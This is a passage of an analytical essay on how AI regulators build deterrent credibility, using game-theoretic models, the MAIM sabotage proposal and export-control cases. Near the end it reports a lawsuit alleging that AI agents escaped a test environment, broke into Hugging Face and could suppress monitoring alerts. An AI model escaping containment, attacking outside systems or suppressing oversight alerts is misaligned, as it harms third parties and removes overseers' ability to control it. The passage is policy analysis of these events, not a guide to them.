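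Danger is a better reason, as long as the developer can be deterred. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model deserves a high rank because no later penalty can undo it. A violation that would push others to copy it also deserves one, such as an untested release that takes customers from developers that comply. If the market leader complies, the others have less to gain from offending. But the leader can afford the best lawyers, and if it fought, it might tie up both of the regulator's teams, which would have the same effect as two defiers at the top of the ranking. The regulator should therefore rank the leader first only if the penalty is clearly larger than what the leader would gain from offending.

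A list of company names may also look arbitrary, and a court might object to it. The regulator could rank acts instead, so that a company can leave the top of the list by changing what it does. However, if ten developers all commit the highest-ranked act, each again has only a 20% chance of punishment. The regulator therefore needs a rule for breaking ties, such as punishing whoever offended first. Nobody then wants to be first, although the rule would be hard to apply if several developers released their models on the same day.

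### Whether leniency looks like weakness

A regulator that follows a priority order lets some violations pass when it is busy, and onlookers may take this for timidity. In the model in Levine and Ohanian's *When to Appease and When to Punish* (2024), appeasement is a sign of strength in one equilibrium and a sign of weakness in another, depending on whether a strong deterrer would have made the same concession.

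Publishing the order in advance helps onlookers to judge this. In an earlier example without a published order, one dropped case cut a developer's confidence that the regulator was tough from 50% to 20%. Suppose instead that the regulator has published an order, and that a tough regulator drops 90% of low-priority cases when it is busy, while a timid one drops 95%. After seeing one of these cases dropped, the developer is still 49% sure that the regulator is tough. An explanation given only after the case is dropped would be less convincing, because a timid regulator could give the same one. John McNaughton's plan to publicise how unusual South Vietnam was, if the war went badly, had this weakness.

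Ranking cases by priority makes leniency in the top cases far more damaging to a regulator's reputation. Suppose a tough regulator would drop only 5% of its highest-priority cases and a timid one would drop 80%. A developer who starts out 50% confident that the regulator is tough will be only 6% confident after seeing it drop one of these cases. A regulator should therefore give a case top priority only if it is prepared to pursue it to the end.

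The regulator also cannot exempt developers at the bottom of the list. In the example, number 10 complies only because it expects the regulator to reach it once the others have complied. If the regulator has staff to spare and still ignores number 10, developers would be right to attribute its leniency to a lack of resolve rather than a lack of capacity.

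## Whether more challengers make a bluff easier to call

A regulator that lacks resolve can still deter developers as long as none of them tests it. A test becomes more likely with more developers, because only one has to be bold enough to try or informed enough to know that the regulator is bluffing. But with more developers, the regulator also has more to lose by letting the first violation pass, and each developer has more rivals that might take the risk in its place.

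### The chance of a test

If each of n developers has a 5% chance of breaking the rule in a given year, whatever the others do, the chance of at least one test is

1 − 0.95^n

This is about 10% with two developers, 54% with fifteen and 64% with twenty.

The formula assumes that the developers decide independently. If they all relied on the same legal advice and reached the same decision, the chance would stay at 5% however many there were. The formula also assumes that each developer's chance stays at 5% as the group grows, which is doubtful if developers prefer to let someone else go first.

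### What onlookers learn from one test

Suppose developers think there is a one in three chance that a regulator is tough. A tough regulator punishes 90% of violations and a reluctant one punishes 30%, and everyone sees whether each violation is punished. Developers would then put the chance that the first violation is punished at (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.3), or 50%.

If the first violation goes unpunished, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the regulator is tough at

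(1/3 × 0.1) ÷ (1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.7) = 1/15

or about 7%. If the regulator punishes it, the chance is

(1/3 × 0.9) ÷ (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3) = 3/5

The last column of the table shows how much a developer must stand to gain before a violation is worth risking a $40 million penalty.

| | Chance that the regulator is tough | Chance that it punishes the next violation | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
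| Before any test | 33% | 50% | $20 million |
| After an unpunished test | 7% | 34% | $13.6 million |
| After a punished test | 60% | 66% | $26.4 million |

A developer with $16 million to gain holds back at first but goes ahead after seeing a test go unpunished. Every other developer in the same position does the same, so one failure to punish does more damage when nineteen developers are watching than when only one is.

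Uber published a rule of this kind when its rivals Lyft and Sidecar were offering rides from drivers without taxi licences and regulators in most American cities had not stopped them. In *Principled Innovation* (2013), the company announced that it would start the same service wherever a competitor had operated for 30 days without direct enforcement, which it would treat as "tacit approval". It would stay out where enforcement had been clear and consistent. Uber thought its rivals were betting that regulators would act too late, after the services had won enough popular support.

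This was Uber's own account of its motives, and Uber may also have hoped to push regulators into a decision. In *Whither Uber*, Edelman (2016) warned that forgiving such violations could start a race to the bottom, where one company after another ignores the rules and companies with a culture of ignoring laws compete best.

### Why a reluctant regulator might punish anyway

The regulator in the accounting-rule example loses 6 by punishing a case and 5 from each further challenge. Suppose each onlooker is 10 percentage points more likely to challenge if the regulator lets the case pass than if it punishes. Punishing then saves the regulator an expected 0.5 per onlooker, so it breaks even at 12 onlookers. With two developers there is one onlooker, and the regulator lets the case pass because punishing would save only 0.5. With twenty developers there are 19 onlookers, and the regulator punishes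 because doing so saves 9.5. Its threat is therefore a bluff against two developers but not against twenty, although it loses 6 by punishing in either case.

The chain-store models rely on the same incentive, but it weakens if onlookers have other ways to learn about the deterrer. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) adds a stream of outside news about whether the store is tough. The store then has less reason to build a reputation, and it may never deter everyone, no matter how many markets remain or how patient it is. A regulator would have the same problem if budget hearings and leaked emails kept revealing its reluctance.

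A larger group protects a bluff only if this incentive is strong. A regulator that always backs down when tested has about a 10% chance of being exposed in a given year if it faces two developers. With twenty developers, it is tested in 64% of years, so its bluff is safer only if it backs down in fewer than about 15% of those tests (10 ÷ 64). Weak defenders in Tingley and Walter's experiment backed down far more often, giving way to the first of eight entrants about half the time even after practice. An agency with experienced lawyers might back down less often, but the experiment is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that larger groups make bluffs easier to expose.

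### Why every developer might wait for another

A developer that stands to gain $24 million and holds the beliefs in the table can expect 24 − (0.5 × 40), or $4 million, if it breaks the rule now. If it lets another developer go first, there is a 50% chance that the regulator does nothing. The waiting developer would then break the rule too and expect $10.4 million. Otherwise it would hold back and get nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $5.2 million on average, which is $1.2 million more than breaking the rule now, minus the cost of the delay.

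If a month's delay costs $0.6 million, a developer gains by waiting only when the chance that someone else will test the regulator that month is above 50%. When all the developers are alike, each has to test just often enough that every developer faces exactly a 50% chance of someone else testing. If several tests in one month reveal no more than one would, the results depend on the number of developers as follows.

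| Developers | Chance that a given developer tests this month | Chance of at least one test | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 3.6% | 52% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% | 0.70 |

In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) found a similar pattern among firms that have a risky opportunity and can watch whether others invest. Once the group is large enough, adding more firms "simply increases the number who delay".

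In their model, firms also learn from inaction. A firm that finds an opportunity takes it as a sign that conditions are good, but becomes more pessimistic when few others invest. With very many firms, a quiet period ends in either a surge of investment or a collapse. Investment can collapse even when it would have been profitable, according to Ohio State University's lecture notes on the model. Likewise, if developers are all waiting for someone else to test a rule, each might assume that its rivals' lawyers had advised against testing it, and the bluff could survive for years.

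In the simpler example, where inaction reveals nothing, waiting only postpones the test. The first test comes after an average of 1.3 months with two developers and 1.9 months with twenty. If a month's delay cost only $50,000, the averages would be about 12 and 23 months. So a larger group protects a bluff for a useful length of time only if waiting is cheap.

### What people do when someone has to go first

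Economists call a similar problem the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one member pays a cost, and each would prefer that somebody else paid it. If c is the cost, b is the benefit and n is the size of the group, theory puts the chance of at least one volunteer at

1 − (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

which falls as the group grows. The example above is the same problem with c/b equal to one half.

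Experiments do not support this prediction. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, ran the game once with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 67% of the groups of three had a volunteer, close to the 65% that theory predicts. But all 16 groups with 15 or more members had one. In the two groups of about 100, around a fifth of the members volunteered, while theory predicts less than 1%. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups were still more likely to have at least one volunteer.

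Some of these volunteers may have acted out of kindness, which a developer has little reason to show its competitors. People also delay when they can. In an experiment that Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes to find one investor. About 84% succeeded, roughly two-thirds of them in the last moments.

Some people choose to go first. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, asked participants to give up $1 or $4 to help someone who had missed out on a bonus. Between 15% and 36% wanted to be the one who helped and volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the cost and on whether the others would learn who had helped. Even at 15%, a group of twenty has a 96% chance of including at least one such person.

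A developer would go first for the profit. One with $36 million to gain would break the rule whether or not the regulator had punished the last offender, because a gain of $26.4 million would justify the risk in either case. It therefore has no reason to wait and see what happens to others. If 5% of developers were in this position, the chance that at least one would test the regulator would rise from 10% with two developers to 64% with twenty, because these developers don't become more cautious as the group grows. Waiting protects a bluff when developers have similar stakes, but AI developers' stakes are very unequal.

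### Races and joint tests

Competition can also make waiting too expensive. The developer with $24 million to gain would go ahead immediately if a month's delay cost it more than $1.2 million, even if it were certain that a rival was about to test the rule. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models two firms where the first to invest wins a larger market share and the second learns from the first. The firms either race to invest or each wait for the other to go first. Mason and Weeds (2003) found that the fear of a rival moving first can eliminate the value of waiting.

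Whether AI developers race to challenge a rule or wait for someone else to do it probably depends on the rule. A developer could lose many customers if a safety test held up a release for three months, so several might race to skip the test. Few customers would leave because of a reporting requirement, so a developer could wait years for someone else to challenge it.

A race may lead several developers to test the regulator at once. None of them can then learn from the others, and the regulator has fewer onlookers left to impress. The regulator may also have too few lawyers to take them all to court. These effects make a bluff easier to call.

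If the regulator survives a joint test, however, the next one becomes harder to organise. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models attacks that succeed only if enough people join in, such as bank runs or speculation against a currency. A failed attack shows that the target is not very weak. Suppose developers think the share of the industry needed to defeat a rule is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%. If 40% of them defy it together and the regulator holds firm, the share needed must be above 40%. The chance that a revolt by 60% would succeed then falls from 60% to 33%, so a developer that wants at least a 50% chance of success will no longer join.

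In the model, a new attack becomes possible only when fresh information arrives, so quiet periods alternate with periods in which an attack could happen at any time. For a regulator, that information might be news of a budget cut or a lost appeal.

### When the result is private

A bluffing regulator may be less safe if onlookers cannot see how each test ended. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies two players who take turns deciding whether to try something risky. Each sees what the other does but not whether it paid off. When one player keeps trying, the other suspects that it has succeeded and becomes more willing to try too. Each player therefore has a reason to continue after a failure, in the hope that the other will help find out whether the risk pays off.

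Suppose two developers think there is a 50% chance that a regulator is bluffing, and each attempt to get round its rule costs 1. An attempt has a 20% chance of earning 10 if the regulator is bluffing and no chance if it isn't. Each developer values a payoff in the next round 10% less than the same payoff now. By the formulas in Renault and colleagues' model, the developers give up after a combined five failed attempts if the results are public, although seven would be best for the pair. If the results are private and neither developer randomises, together they make between seven and 14.

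The model has only two players, so it can't show how the effect changes in a larger group. It also requires the attempts to be visible. If developers could hide their violations as well as the results, they would learn nothing from each other.

### When developers have reputations to protect

A developer may fight one regulator to discourage the others, as in the earlier example of the New York fine. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses this idea to explain why strong states' threats against much weaker ones often fail. The weaker state resists to discourage later demands. The stronger state could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but it tends to underestimate how much the weaker state values its reputation.

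Sechser's main example is Finland. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded several islands, a naval base at Hankö and a change to the border near Leningrad. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes how Soviet negotiators pointed to places on a map and asked whether Finland might give up this island or that one. The Finns saw this as an attempt to find out how much they would concede, and refused to go along with it. The Soviet Union invaded, and Finland eventually lost more territory than the original demands had covered, although the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. The land also mattered for Finland's defence, so the case can't show how much of its resistance was about reputation.

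*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) examines more than 200 coercive threats and provides broader evidence for the idea that states give in more readily when they don't expect further challenges.

The number of regulators matters in the same way for an AI laboratory. Suppose obeying New York's demand would cost a laboratory 10 and fighting it would cost 16. If obeying makes every other regulator 20 percentage points more likely to make a demand that also costs 10, each of those regulators adds 2 to the expected cost of obeying. With one other regulator, obeying costs 12 and the laboratory obeys. With four others, obeying costs 18 and the laboratory fights, even if it is sure that New York is serious.

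A tougher threat may not solve this problem. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power makes threats more believable but promises of restraint less believable. It supports this with a survey experiment in which Americans considered an imaginary dispute with China. A single settlement binding all five regulators would reassure the laboratory more than a larger fine from one of them.

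### Conditions that help or hurt a bluff

The conditions that favour testing a threat seem stronger among the fifteen or so leading AI developers, because their stakes are unequal and many lose customers by waiting. A regulator that threatens all of them should expect an early test of any rule that is expensive to obey, and should decide in advance whether it is willing to punish the first offender.

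| Condition | Calling a bluff becomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers would break the rule even after seeing another punished | Easier as the group grows | A larger group is more likely to include one |
| Developers are alike and delay is cheap | Harder as the group grows | Each waits for another to run the risk |
| Delay costs developers customers | Easier | Learning from a rival's test is not worth the wait |
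| Tests come one at a time and the results are public | Harder before the first test, easier after one goes unpunished | The regulator has more reason to punish the first offender, but a lapse informs everyone |
| Many developers test at once | Easier | The regulator has fewer onlookers to deter and may run out of lawyers |
| A joint test has recently failed | Harder until new information arrives | Developers know that the regulator is not very weak |
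| Developers see one another's tests but not the results | Easier, at least with two developers | Persistence looks like success |
| Onlookers learn about the regulator from other sources | Easier | Punishing does less for its reputation |
| Each developer answers to several regulators | Easier | Giving in to one may invite demands from the rest |

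## Whether other developers can see the punishment

Punishing one developer can deter another only if the other finds out about it. In an earlier example, a regulator needed 12 onlookers to break even by punishing. If there are 15 developers, punishing one leaves 14 onlookers. If three of them never hear about the case, only 11 can learn from it, and the regulator should not punish the violation.

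### When the evidence is unreliable

In the chain-store models, every entrant sees every fight, so a store that gives way once permanently loses its reputation for toughness. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a deterrer whose conduct outsiders see only through unreliable signals. They proved that such a deterrer can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be credible if everyone knew its real preferences.

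Their main example fits a regulator if we relabel it. Each year an agency either works hard or coasts, and a new developer decides whether to comply. The agency's payoffs are:

| | Developer complies | Developer defies |
|---|---|---|
| Agency works hard | 2 | 0 |
| Agency coasts | 3 | 1 |

Coasting always earns the agency 1 more than working hard. The developer prefers to comply if it thinks the agency is more than 50% likely to work hard. In a single year, the agency would therefore coast, the developer would defy it, and the agency would get 1. It would get 2 if it could convince developers that it works hard.

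Suppose developers can't see how hard the agency works, only whether it announces a major penalty. It does so in 80% of the years when it works hard and 40% of the years when it coasts. Developers start out 99% sure the agency always works hard, and think there is a 1% chance that it always coasts. After a year with no announcement, they are still 97% sure it works hard. One year of coasting barely hurts the agency's reputation, so it has little reason not to coast again. But if it coasts for ten years and announces penalties in four of them, developers' confidence falls to 68%, and after twenty years at the same rate it falls to 5%.

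A reluctant agency can't hide its reluctance forever by working hard every year. If developers expected it to work hard every year, they would expect the same conduct from a reluctant agency as from a tough one, and they would learn nothing about which type they faced from a year without penalties. The agency could then reduce its effort without harming its reputation, so it would. It must therefore reduce its effort at least some of the time, and over enough years developers will see enough evidence to recognize that it is reluctant.

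This does not contradict Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee for patient deterrers, because their result concerns the average payoff measured from the start. A patient agency can benefit from its reputation for a long time before losing it. Afterwards, in the example, the best average payoff that a patient agency can sustain is

2 − (1 − p) ÷ (p − q)

where p is the chance of an announcement in a hard-working year and q is the chance in a lazy one. With 80% and 40%, this is 1.5. If the announcements were a better guide to the agency's work, at 90% and 10%, it would be almost 1.9. Developers can comply more readily after a year with a penalty than after a year without one, which gives even a reluctant agency a reason to work. But nothing guarantees this outcome, and the payoff could also fall to 1.

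The theorem does not apply to an agency that would punish violations for its own immediate benefit, and it requires developers to keep receiving informative signs whatever they do. In the chain-store game, nobody learns anything about the store while every entrant stays out, so a store that deterred everyone could keep its reputation. Cripps and colleagues also suggest that reputations can last if something keeps renewing doubt about what the deterrer is like. A new director every few years might do that for an agency, because developers would again be unsure whether it was tough.

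### News about the regulator itself

In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, entrants see every fight perfectly but also receive outside news about whether the store is tough. As the number of markets grows, the store deters all the early entrants, however small their initial suspicion that it is tough, if and only if a fight costs no more than a threshold. This threshold is always above zero but below the value of keeping out all future entrants. It rises with the penalty and falls with the entrant's gain from entering.

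For a very patient regulator, the threshold depends on how quickly news alone would expose a weak one. If developers gain $10 million from a violation and risk a $40 million penalty, the threshold depends on how long the news would take to reduce the odds of a tough regulator to a quarter of their starting level. If the news follows a bell curve and cuts those odds by 12% in a typical year, the threshold is, by a rough calculation, about 12 times the value of preventing one violation. If it cuts them by half, the threshold is only about twice that value. A regulator that loses five times the value of one prevented violation whenever it punishes could deter everyone in the first case but not in the second.

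When the news reveals almost everything, having many future challengers hardly helps the regulator deter developers. They hold back only if they already think there is more than a 25% chance that the regulator is tough, the same condition as for the last entrant in the chain-store game.

Openness can therefore help or hurt a reluctant regulator. Reliable announcements of penalties give it a reason to keep punishing, but leaks about its reluctance weaken that reason.

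### Sabotage as a punishment

The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) involves much less public evidence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power will let a rival use AI to gain a monopoly on strategic power. A rival that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate the others. States would therefore disable a threatening project, and each should expect the others to do so.

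Their ladder of responses starts with spying and hidden sabotage. They compare the sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer program aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment. Next come cyberattacks that the victim can recognise as attacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally a wider conflict. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

They also write that each side's readiness to act "must be common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates. Yet one advantage they see in some cyberattacks is that these leave few visible signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. These aims conflict, because a state can announce a general policy of sabotage while hiding each act, but onlookers then have to take the policy on trust.

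Critics of MAIM object that its red lines are unclear, that AI progress is hard to observe, and that states might not follow through. All three problems would make it harder to build a reputation.

- **Unclear lines.** According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the risk is unacceptable. The line therefore depends on what rivals privately believe. A third state that saw an attack would not know whether the victim had used too many chips, automated too much of its research or merely alarmed someone.
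- **Hidden progress.** If a rival leaves a dangerous project alone, onlookers can't tell whether it lacked the resolve to attack or didn't know how far the project had got.
- **Doubtful follow-through.** The higher steps risk war between nuclear powers. A state might be quite willing to interfere with a rival's software but not to bomb its data centres, and success at the first would say little about the second.

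Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds and signalling intent among the hard problems of deterrence. They propose inspections to make projects easier to observe, perhaps conducted by AI systems that would report only whether a facility was keeping to its declared limits. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence was still the best option.

That may be right, since MAIM's credibility depends mainly on states' interests. A state that fears for its survival has a strong reason to act whatever it did last time, and Daryl Press would expect its rivals to judge the threat on that basis. If so, few other developers would need to see a punishment for MAIM to deter them. But the argument is weaker for a project that is worrying but not an obvious threat to survival, and a state's past conduct would matter more in that case.

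### What a failed training run tells onlookers

Suppose that a large AI project fails, and an onlooker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain state sabotages projects of this kind. Sabotaged projects fail 80% of the time, and others fail 30% of the time for ordinary reasons such as faulty chips or bad data. When the onlooker hears about the failure, it raises its estimate to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%

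A state that had done nothing would gain just as much from the failure. Covert sabotage therefore makes bluffing easier, because a state can gain a reputation from accidents it did not cause.

If the project is secret, and outsiders learn of only one failure in five and no successes, the onlooker will usually hear nothing. That silence lowers its estimate slightly, to 47%, even if the sabotage worked perfectly.

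The victim of sabotage might know more than other developers, because it can search its own computers for an intruder. So sabotage may give a state a reputation with its victim but not with other developers. But if the victim finds no intruder, it may blame its engineers, fix the supposed fault and start again. If it does find one, it may decide it needs better security and carry on with the project.

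A state that carried out sabotage could use a deliberate leak to tell particular onlookers it was responsible, as the United States used one to reach Khrushchev during the Berlin crisis. But the onlookers would need proof, since a state that had done nothing could make the same claim, and the proof might show the victim how the saboteur got in.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Other developers can learn far more from a lawsuit. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a cyberattack in July, when hundreds of the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that the agents had already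 escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. Any developer can read whom the state is accusing, what it says the company did and which laws it thinks the company broke.

The size of the fine depends on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fine would be $400,000. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled customers, the fine would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants court orders requiring the company to change its practices. Those orders could matter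 more to other developers than the fine, because a rival with a similar testing system might have to rebuild it.

Other developers could still draw the wrong lesson. Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited a disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Rivals might conclude that they should publish less. But the state also complains that OpenAI gave investigators little useful information and publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, so rivals might instead conclude that they should disclose everything. California could resolve this ambiguity by promising lower penalties for developers that report their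 own incidents, and then visibly keeping the promise.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. If other developers agree, some may expect to be sued next. Others may think OpenAI's real mistake was letting its agents attack an outside company, and that their own incidents differ because no outsider noticed them.

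The state moved quickly, serving a subpoena on September 30 and suing 47 days later, about four months after the attack. This is good evidence that it is willing to open a case against a large developer. The court has not yet ruled, so the case is much weaker evidence that the state would persist through years of appeals.

### The safety laws

California already had an AI safety law when the Hugging Face attack happened. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident. The attorney general sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Developers may therefore learn a good deal about the attorney general from the suit,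 but not much about how a court would apply SB 53.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. When it made its first accusation in February, over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that by September the watchdog was alleging at least three violations that year. OpenAI promises in its framework to rate each new model's risk in four categories, including loss of control, but it had published no such ratings for three releases between June and September. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under a separate internal framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

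Other developers can check much of this, since the framework and the reports on each model are public, but they can't see whether the state is investigating. A regulator that is quietly building a case looks like one that has decided to do nothing, so a long silence can damage a regulator's reputation even while it is investigating.

New York's RAISE Act has no record yet, and the European Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models dates only from August 2026. The Commission can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fines differ greatly:

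| Law | Maximum fine | Share of revenue for a company with $500 million a year | Share for a company with $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.01%, then 0.03% |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% or a little more | 3% |

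New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is always below 0.2% of a year's revenue because the law's revenue threshold is $500 million. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. For that company, the European maximum is $300 million, 300 times as much.

### What a small fine reveals

Developers learn from a rival's punishment both how likely punishment is and how much they would lose. Suppose a developer would gain $5 million from a violation. Before New York brings its first case, the developer puts the chance of punishment at 20% and fears it would lose $40 million, mostly from lost customers. The expected loss is $8 million, so it complies. New York then fines a rival $1 million. The rival spends another $1 million on lawyers, and its customers stay. The developer now puts the chance of punishment at 60% but the loss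 at only $2 million. The expected loss is now $1.2 million, so it breaks the rule.

The regulator is now three times as credible but deters less than before. The maximum fine was already public, but the developer learned from the case how customers would react. A regulator that can impose only small fines should therefore choose its first case carefully. It might wait for a violation that customers will mind, or one where it can also obtain a court order delaying a release. If it has neither, it may do better to settle privately so that developers remain unsure how customers would react, at least until the legislature raises the fines.

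Private settlements make the public evidence of the regulator's work less reliable. If the penalty is small, publicizing it removes other developers' fear of an unknown loss, while keeping it secret gradually weakens their belief that the regulator acts at all. Raising the penalty would solve the problem with publicity without making developers doubt that the regulator acts.

### Whether developers have changed their conduct

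OpenAI has changed some of its practices since July. It said in August that it was isolating its tests more thoroughly, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. The same month, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). All this happened before the attorney general announced an investigation in September, so the suit can't have caused it. The company may have been responding to the attack itself, or trying to influence what the state did next. It may also have wanted its rivals to face the same rules.

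Developers had already responded in different ways to another California law, AB 2013, which requires them to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj reports in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs, while xAI sued to block the law. The state had not yet enforced the law against anyone. Some developers will therefore comply with an easy rule without seeing anyone punished, and another may challenge the rule in court before the state punishes anyone. A victory for xAI would be as visible as a fine and could encourage developers to challenge other disclosure laws.

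The suit against OpenAI was less than three weeks old in early December, too soon to expect much evidence of its effect on other developers. Even if they improve their testing, the suit may not be the reason, because the attack alone gave them cause to check their own systems. Their disclosures may be better evidence of how they interpret the suit. If they start to report more of their own incidents, they have probably concluded that California punishes developers for hiding them. A fall in reports while outsiders keep discovering new incidents would probably mean that developers expect to be punished for reporting them.

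## What reversed export controls teach firms, from ZTE to Nvidia

When a government punishes someone, firms can see whether the punishment lasts. The United States has several times imposed strict export controls on technology, then withdrawn or softened them within months. Such a reversal can mean the threat was a bluff, the penalty was a bargaining chip, or the government's policy had changed.

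The developer in the earlier example would gain $10 million from a violation but complies because it sees a 30% chance of a $40 million penalty, an expected loss of $12 million. If it then sees the regulator withdraw a rival's penalty, its response depends on why it thinks the regulator did so.

- **Bluff.** The developer might lower its estimate of the chance of punishment to 20%. Its expected loss falls to $8 million, and it breaks the rule.
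- **Bargaining chip.** The developer still sees a 30% chance of punishment, but it might now expect an even chance of settling for $20 million instead of $40 million. The average cost of being punished falls to $30 million and the expected loss to $9 million, so it breaks the rule. A developer with nothing to offer the government still expects to lose $12 million, and complies.
- **Policy change.** The developer might see one chance in four that the regulator will abandon this rule as well before punishing anyone. The expected loss is again $9 million, and it breaks the rule. But it has learned nothing about rules that the regulator still cares about.

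The circumstances of a reversal help observers choose between these explanations. A deterrer that was bluffing usually backs down before the penalty hurts anyone and gets little in return. A deterrer that was bargaining lets the penalty take effect, then lifts it in exchange for something. A change of policy normally applies to every firm and often follows a change of leader. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same reversal.

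### ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, supplied American technology to Iran and North Korea. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations and reached a settlement with BIS, according to BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). The law firm Thompson Hine reports that ZTE paid $892 million in penalties at this stage. BIS also imposed a suspended ban on exports to ZTE, which it could activate if the company broke the terms.

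A year later, ZTE told BIS that it had made false statements in two letters about how it had disciplined 39 employees involved in the violations. BIS activated the ban on April 15, 2018. ZTE relied on American components and software, and the ban even covered updates for phones and networks already in use. By May 9 the company had stopped its main operations.

On May 13 President Trump tweeted that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, because China had lost too many jobs, and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. ZTE and the department reached a new settlement on June 8. According to *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018), ZTE had to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow against future penalties, replace its entire management team, and spend ten years under compliance specialists chosen by the department. ZTE paid, and BIS lifted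 the ban on July 13, after 89 days.

The president's message best fits the explanation that the ban was a bargaining chip. He was negotiating with China over trade at the time, and the reason he gave had nothing to do with whether ZTE could be trusted. The ban was not a bluff, since it had shut down most of the company. Policy had not changed either, because the law on exports to Iran stayed the same for everyone else.

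Even after the reversal, ZTE paid more for its false statements ($1 billion) than it had for the 380 violations, so other firms still had good reason not to lie to BIS. But the original seven-year ban would probably have put ZTE out of business, while $1 billion was about 6% of its annual revenue. A company whose government could intervene with the president might reasonably have concluded that the worst it faced from BIS was a large fine and a new board.

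The lesson was less useful to a company without such a government behind it, and not entirely reliable even for a company with one. Members of both parties in Congress objected to the ZTE deal, and the Senate passed a bill that would have restored the ban, though the final act only restricted federal purchases of ZTE equipment. In 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Huawei, a larger Chinese company, and Trump suggested that Huawei might become part of a trade deal. He signed a deal with China in January 2020, but the restrictions stayed.

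### How later targets respond

ZTE is a single case, and nobody has compiled statistics on what firms infer from reversed export controls. The nearest evidence is about states. Timothy Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013) found that governments facing American threats of economic sanctions were more likely to give in if the United States had recently imposed sanctions on a target that resisted, and less likely if it had recently backed down.

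This evidence fits a firm watching BIS better than most evidence on military disputes does, because the punishment is economic and the onlooker is not the party that was threatened. It also agrees with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that countries that had only watched a retreat were more likely to start a dispute afterwards.

Peterson's finding should be applied to export controls with caution, for two reasons. First, Washington chooses whom to threaten, and after backing down it may threaten only when it is confident of its position. Later targets would then have more reason to give in, which would hide part of the damage to its reputation. Second, Peterson compares imposing sanctions with backing down, whereas the United States imposed a penalty on ZTE and then lifted it in return for payment. A later target could take that as evidence of resolve, of a willingness to deal, or of both.

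### The H20 and the H200

Unlike ZTE, Nvidia faced new restrictions without being accused of breaking a rule. It had designed the H20 chip to stay within the existing limits on sales to China, but on April 9, 2025, the government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the chip there. The government gave no grace period for selling existing stock.

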